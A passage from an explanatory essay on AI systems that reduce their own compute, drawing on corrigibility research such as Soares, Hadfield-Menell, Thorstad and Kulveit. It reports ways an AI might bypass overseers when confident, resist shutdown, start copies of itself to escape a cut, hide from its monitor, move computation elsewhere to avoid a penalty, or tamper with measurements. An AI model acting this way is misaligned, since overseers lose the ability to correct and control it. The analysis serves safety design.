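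3 + 7*p* − *e* × (7*p* + 33(1 − *p*))

while full capacity without asking is worth 40*p* − 30, which exceeds 3 once *p* is above 82.5 per cent. The table gives the gain from deferring, compared with the system's best choice alone.

| System's confidence that it is sound | Best choice alone | Gain, overseer never wrong | Gain, overseer wrong 10% of the time | Gain, overseer wrong 20% of the time |
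|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Reduced, worth 3 | 5.60 | 4.38 | 3.16 |
| 90% | Full, worth 6 | 3.30 | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| 95% | Full, worth 8 | 1.65 | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| 99% | Full, worth 9.6 | 0.33 | −0.40 | −1.12 |

At 80 per cent confidence, the system should defer even to an overseer who is wrong 45 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent confidence it should bypass any overseer who is wrong more than about once in 22 decisions. Few human overseers would be that reliable when an alarm goes off at night. Bypassing them is the better choice for everyone if the 99 per cent is accurate, but it is dangerous if the system's confidence is a product of the fault.

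Designers can't solve this by making the system more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such a system is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows when it has more actions to choose from.

The result can also fail in other ways. The system may know something that the overseer doesn't, such as that a cut in the next minute will leave a batch of records half moved. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proof that private information of this kind can lead even a well-intentioned system to resist shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system with another way to learn what people want might disable its switch, find out, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work showing that when people are imperfectly rational, a system that acts on its own understanding of their preferences can serve them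 better than one that obeys.

The biggest assumption is that the system values what its operators value. Suppose a faulty system achieves its own goal at full capacity and values that outcome at 10, even though its operators lose 30. To the system, full capacity is always worth 10 and deferring is worth 8.6, so it has a reason to bypass the overseer. The game therefore gives a well-meaning but uncertain system a reason to step down from full capacity, but gives no such reason to a system with the wrong goals.

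### Designing for correction

For that reason, some researchers have tried to design systems that accept correction even when their goals are wrong. Nate Soares and colleagues called such systems corrigible in 2015. In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops. Each condition has a counterpart for compute. For instance, an agent that notices its throttle has stopped working should report it.

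*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that Soares and colleagues left the problem of finding a working design "wide open", and that their designs provably fail one of their own requirements. That requirement is that any new agents the system creates should also obey the shutdown command. It matters for throttling because an agent that accepts a cut to 20 units of compute after starting a copy of itself elsewhere with 100 hasn't really been reduced.

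One approach is to compensate the system for what it loses. If it expects a score of 10 at full capacity and 3 at reduced capacity, the designers add 7 whenever it is reduced. It then gains nothing by resisting or provoking a cut. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found this approach brittle. In a simple version, the compensation covers only what the system would expect from the moment it reaches the button that triggers the cut, so it can still gain by avoiding the button. For example, it might choose a way of working that keeps it out of its monitor's sight. Compensation also makes the system only indifferent to being reduced, so it has no reason to reduce itself when it should.

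More recent work trains agents to have no preference between long and short runs. Thorstad describes small grid games in which an agent can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five and collect more coins. Ordinary agents learn to press it, while the neutral agents press it about half the time. Thorstad objects that a neutral agent may give up a longer run that would do a lot of good. A system with the same neutrality about compute would choose between full and reduced capacity at random, with equal odds. It would have no reason to resist a cut, but neutrality wouldn't help it decide when to make one.

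Thorstad also suggests a more modest aim, using the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. A system could similarly prefer full capacity in general but prefer to give it up when asked. This seems more achievable than indifference, and it fits the experiments in which clear instructions mostly ended the resistance. But it requires somebody to ask, so it doesn't cover a system that is the first to notice its own fault.

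### A price on thinking

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit has suggested giving an AI a small penalty for every bit that changes anywhere in the system, with the penalty rising steeply as the amount of processing grows. The AI would then have its own reason to use no more compute than a task was worth, and nobody would have to throttle it.

Suppose the penalty is the square of the units used, divided by 1,000. The penalty is then 0.4 for 20 units and 10 for 100. If a task is worth 10 and needs only 20 units, the AI has no reason to use more. Developers already train models with milder penalties of this kind to save money. Sun and colleagues report that Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget on each problem, and that Thinking Machines Lab penalised its model Inkling for every token.

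The penalty only works if the AI values nothing else much more than avoiding it. An AI pursuing a goal that it values at 1,000 would accept a penalty of 10 to use all 100 units of compute. The designers could increase the penalty, but then the AI might also give up on difficult useful work.

A penalty on the AI's own computation also gives it a reason to move that computation elsewhere, for instance by writing an ordinary program and running it on another machine. To prevent that, the designers would have to count all the computation the AI causes, which is much harder to measure.

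The penalty also applies to reasoning about safety. The models that Fu and colleagues tested often needed long reasoning to spot the hidden purpose of a harmful request. An AI penalized for every step of reasoning may do less of this checking unless its designers exempt it, which would require a way to tell safety reasoning from the rest.

A penalty applied in training may not carry over to new situations. L1 was much worse at controlling its length on subjects outside its training, even though this skill was harmless and the model had no incentive to drop it. Kulveit proposed the penalty as one of many safeguards and thought it would work best combined with others. It is better suited to discouraging wasted computation than to restraining a system with a strong incentive to think more.

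### Deciding when to return

A system that has reduced itself also has to decide when to return to full capacity, and the reduction leaves it less able to do so. Even at full capacity, models choose their own reasoning effort about as well as chance. A reduced system has to judge whether its fault is gone with less compute, and possibly with the fault still present. It may return too early because it missed the problem, or stay reduced unnecessarily because it can't rule the problem out.

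A reduced agent may also be unable to carry out the steps for restoring itself. Suppose it reduces itself partly by shrinking its context window, and the restoration instructions were in the part it can no longer read. Or suppose checking the databases before restoration takes 30 units of compute and the reduced mode has only 20. In either case, the agent could not restore itself, even if its judgement were perfect. The restoration steps should therefore run outside the reduced system, for example in a short script.

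| What decides the return | What the reduced system has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A timer | Nothing | Restores full capacity even if the fault remains |
| An outside authority | Supply information and wait | May be slow, busy or wrong |
| A simple fixed rule | Nothing, if other software takes the measurements | Covers only the causes that its designers foresaw |

A timer suits problems that pass by themselves, such as an overloaded server. In the earlier example, full capacity is worth more than reduced capacity only if the chance that the system is sound exceeds 82.5 per cent. If the system is certainly faulty at first and the chance that the fault remains halves every hour, the chance that the system is sound reaches 75 per cent after two hours and 87.5 per cent after three. A three-hour timer would then be reasonable. No timer is long enough if the fault is in the system's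 goals, because waiting doesn't correct it.

A fixed rule can use more evidence than a timer. For the hospital's agent, it might allow the return once the old database has answered within a second for ten minutes and no batch is half moved. The agent can't argue its way past the rule, but it could get around it if it can alter the measurements. Such a rule works well for known technical faults, but after an unexplained alarm an outside authority has to approve the return.

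Conitzer considers the similar decision of whether to switch an AI back on after it has shut itself down. Restarting it could be sensible if people had studied the event and learned enough to be comfortable continuing. If they just restarted it and made the off switch harder to reach, the safeguard would have been pointless. Conitzer worries that competition would push developers to do this repeatedly. A system that temporarily reduces its own capability would create the same temptation, because its owner loses working time with each false alarm and the easiest remedy is to train the system to reduce itself less.

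Slow approval also makes stepping down less attractive to the system. If the system is sound, each hour in the reduced mode loses 7, so a false alarm that lasts ten hours because the manager is asleep loses 70. A system that weighs such losses will tolerate more suspicion before it steps down. An operator could therefore let a self-chosen reduction end on a short timer when the system has reported only a weak doubt and no monitor has raised an alarm. The timer shouldn't apply once a monitor has raised an alarm, since a faulty system could otherwise choose the short reduction to avoid a longer one.
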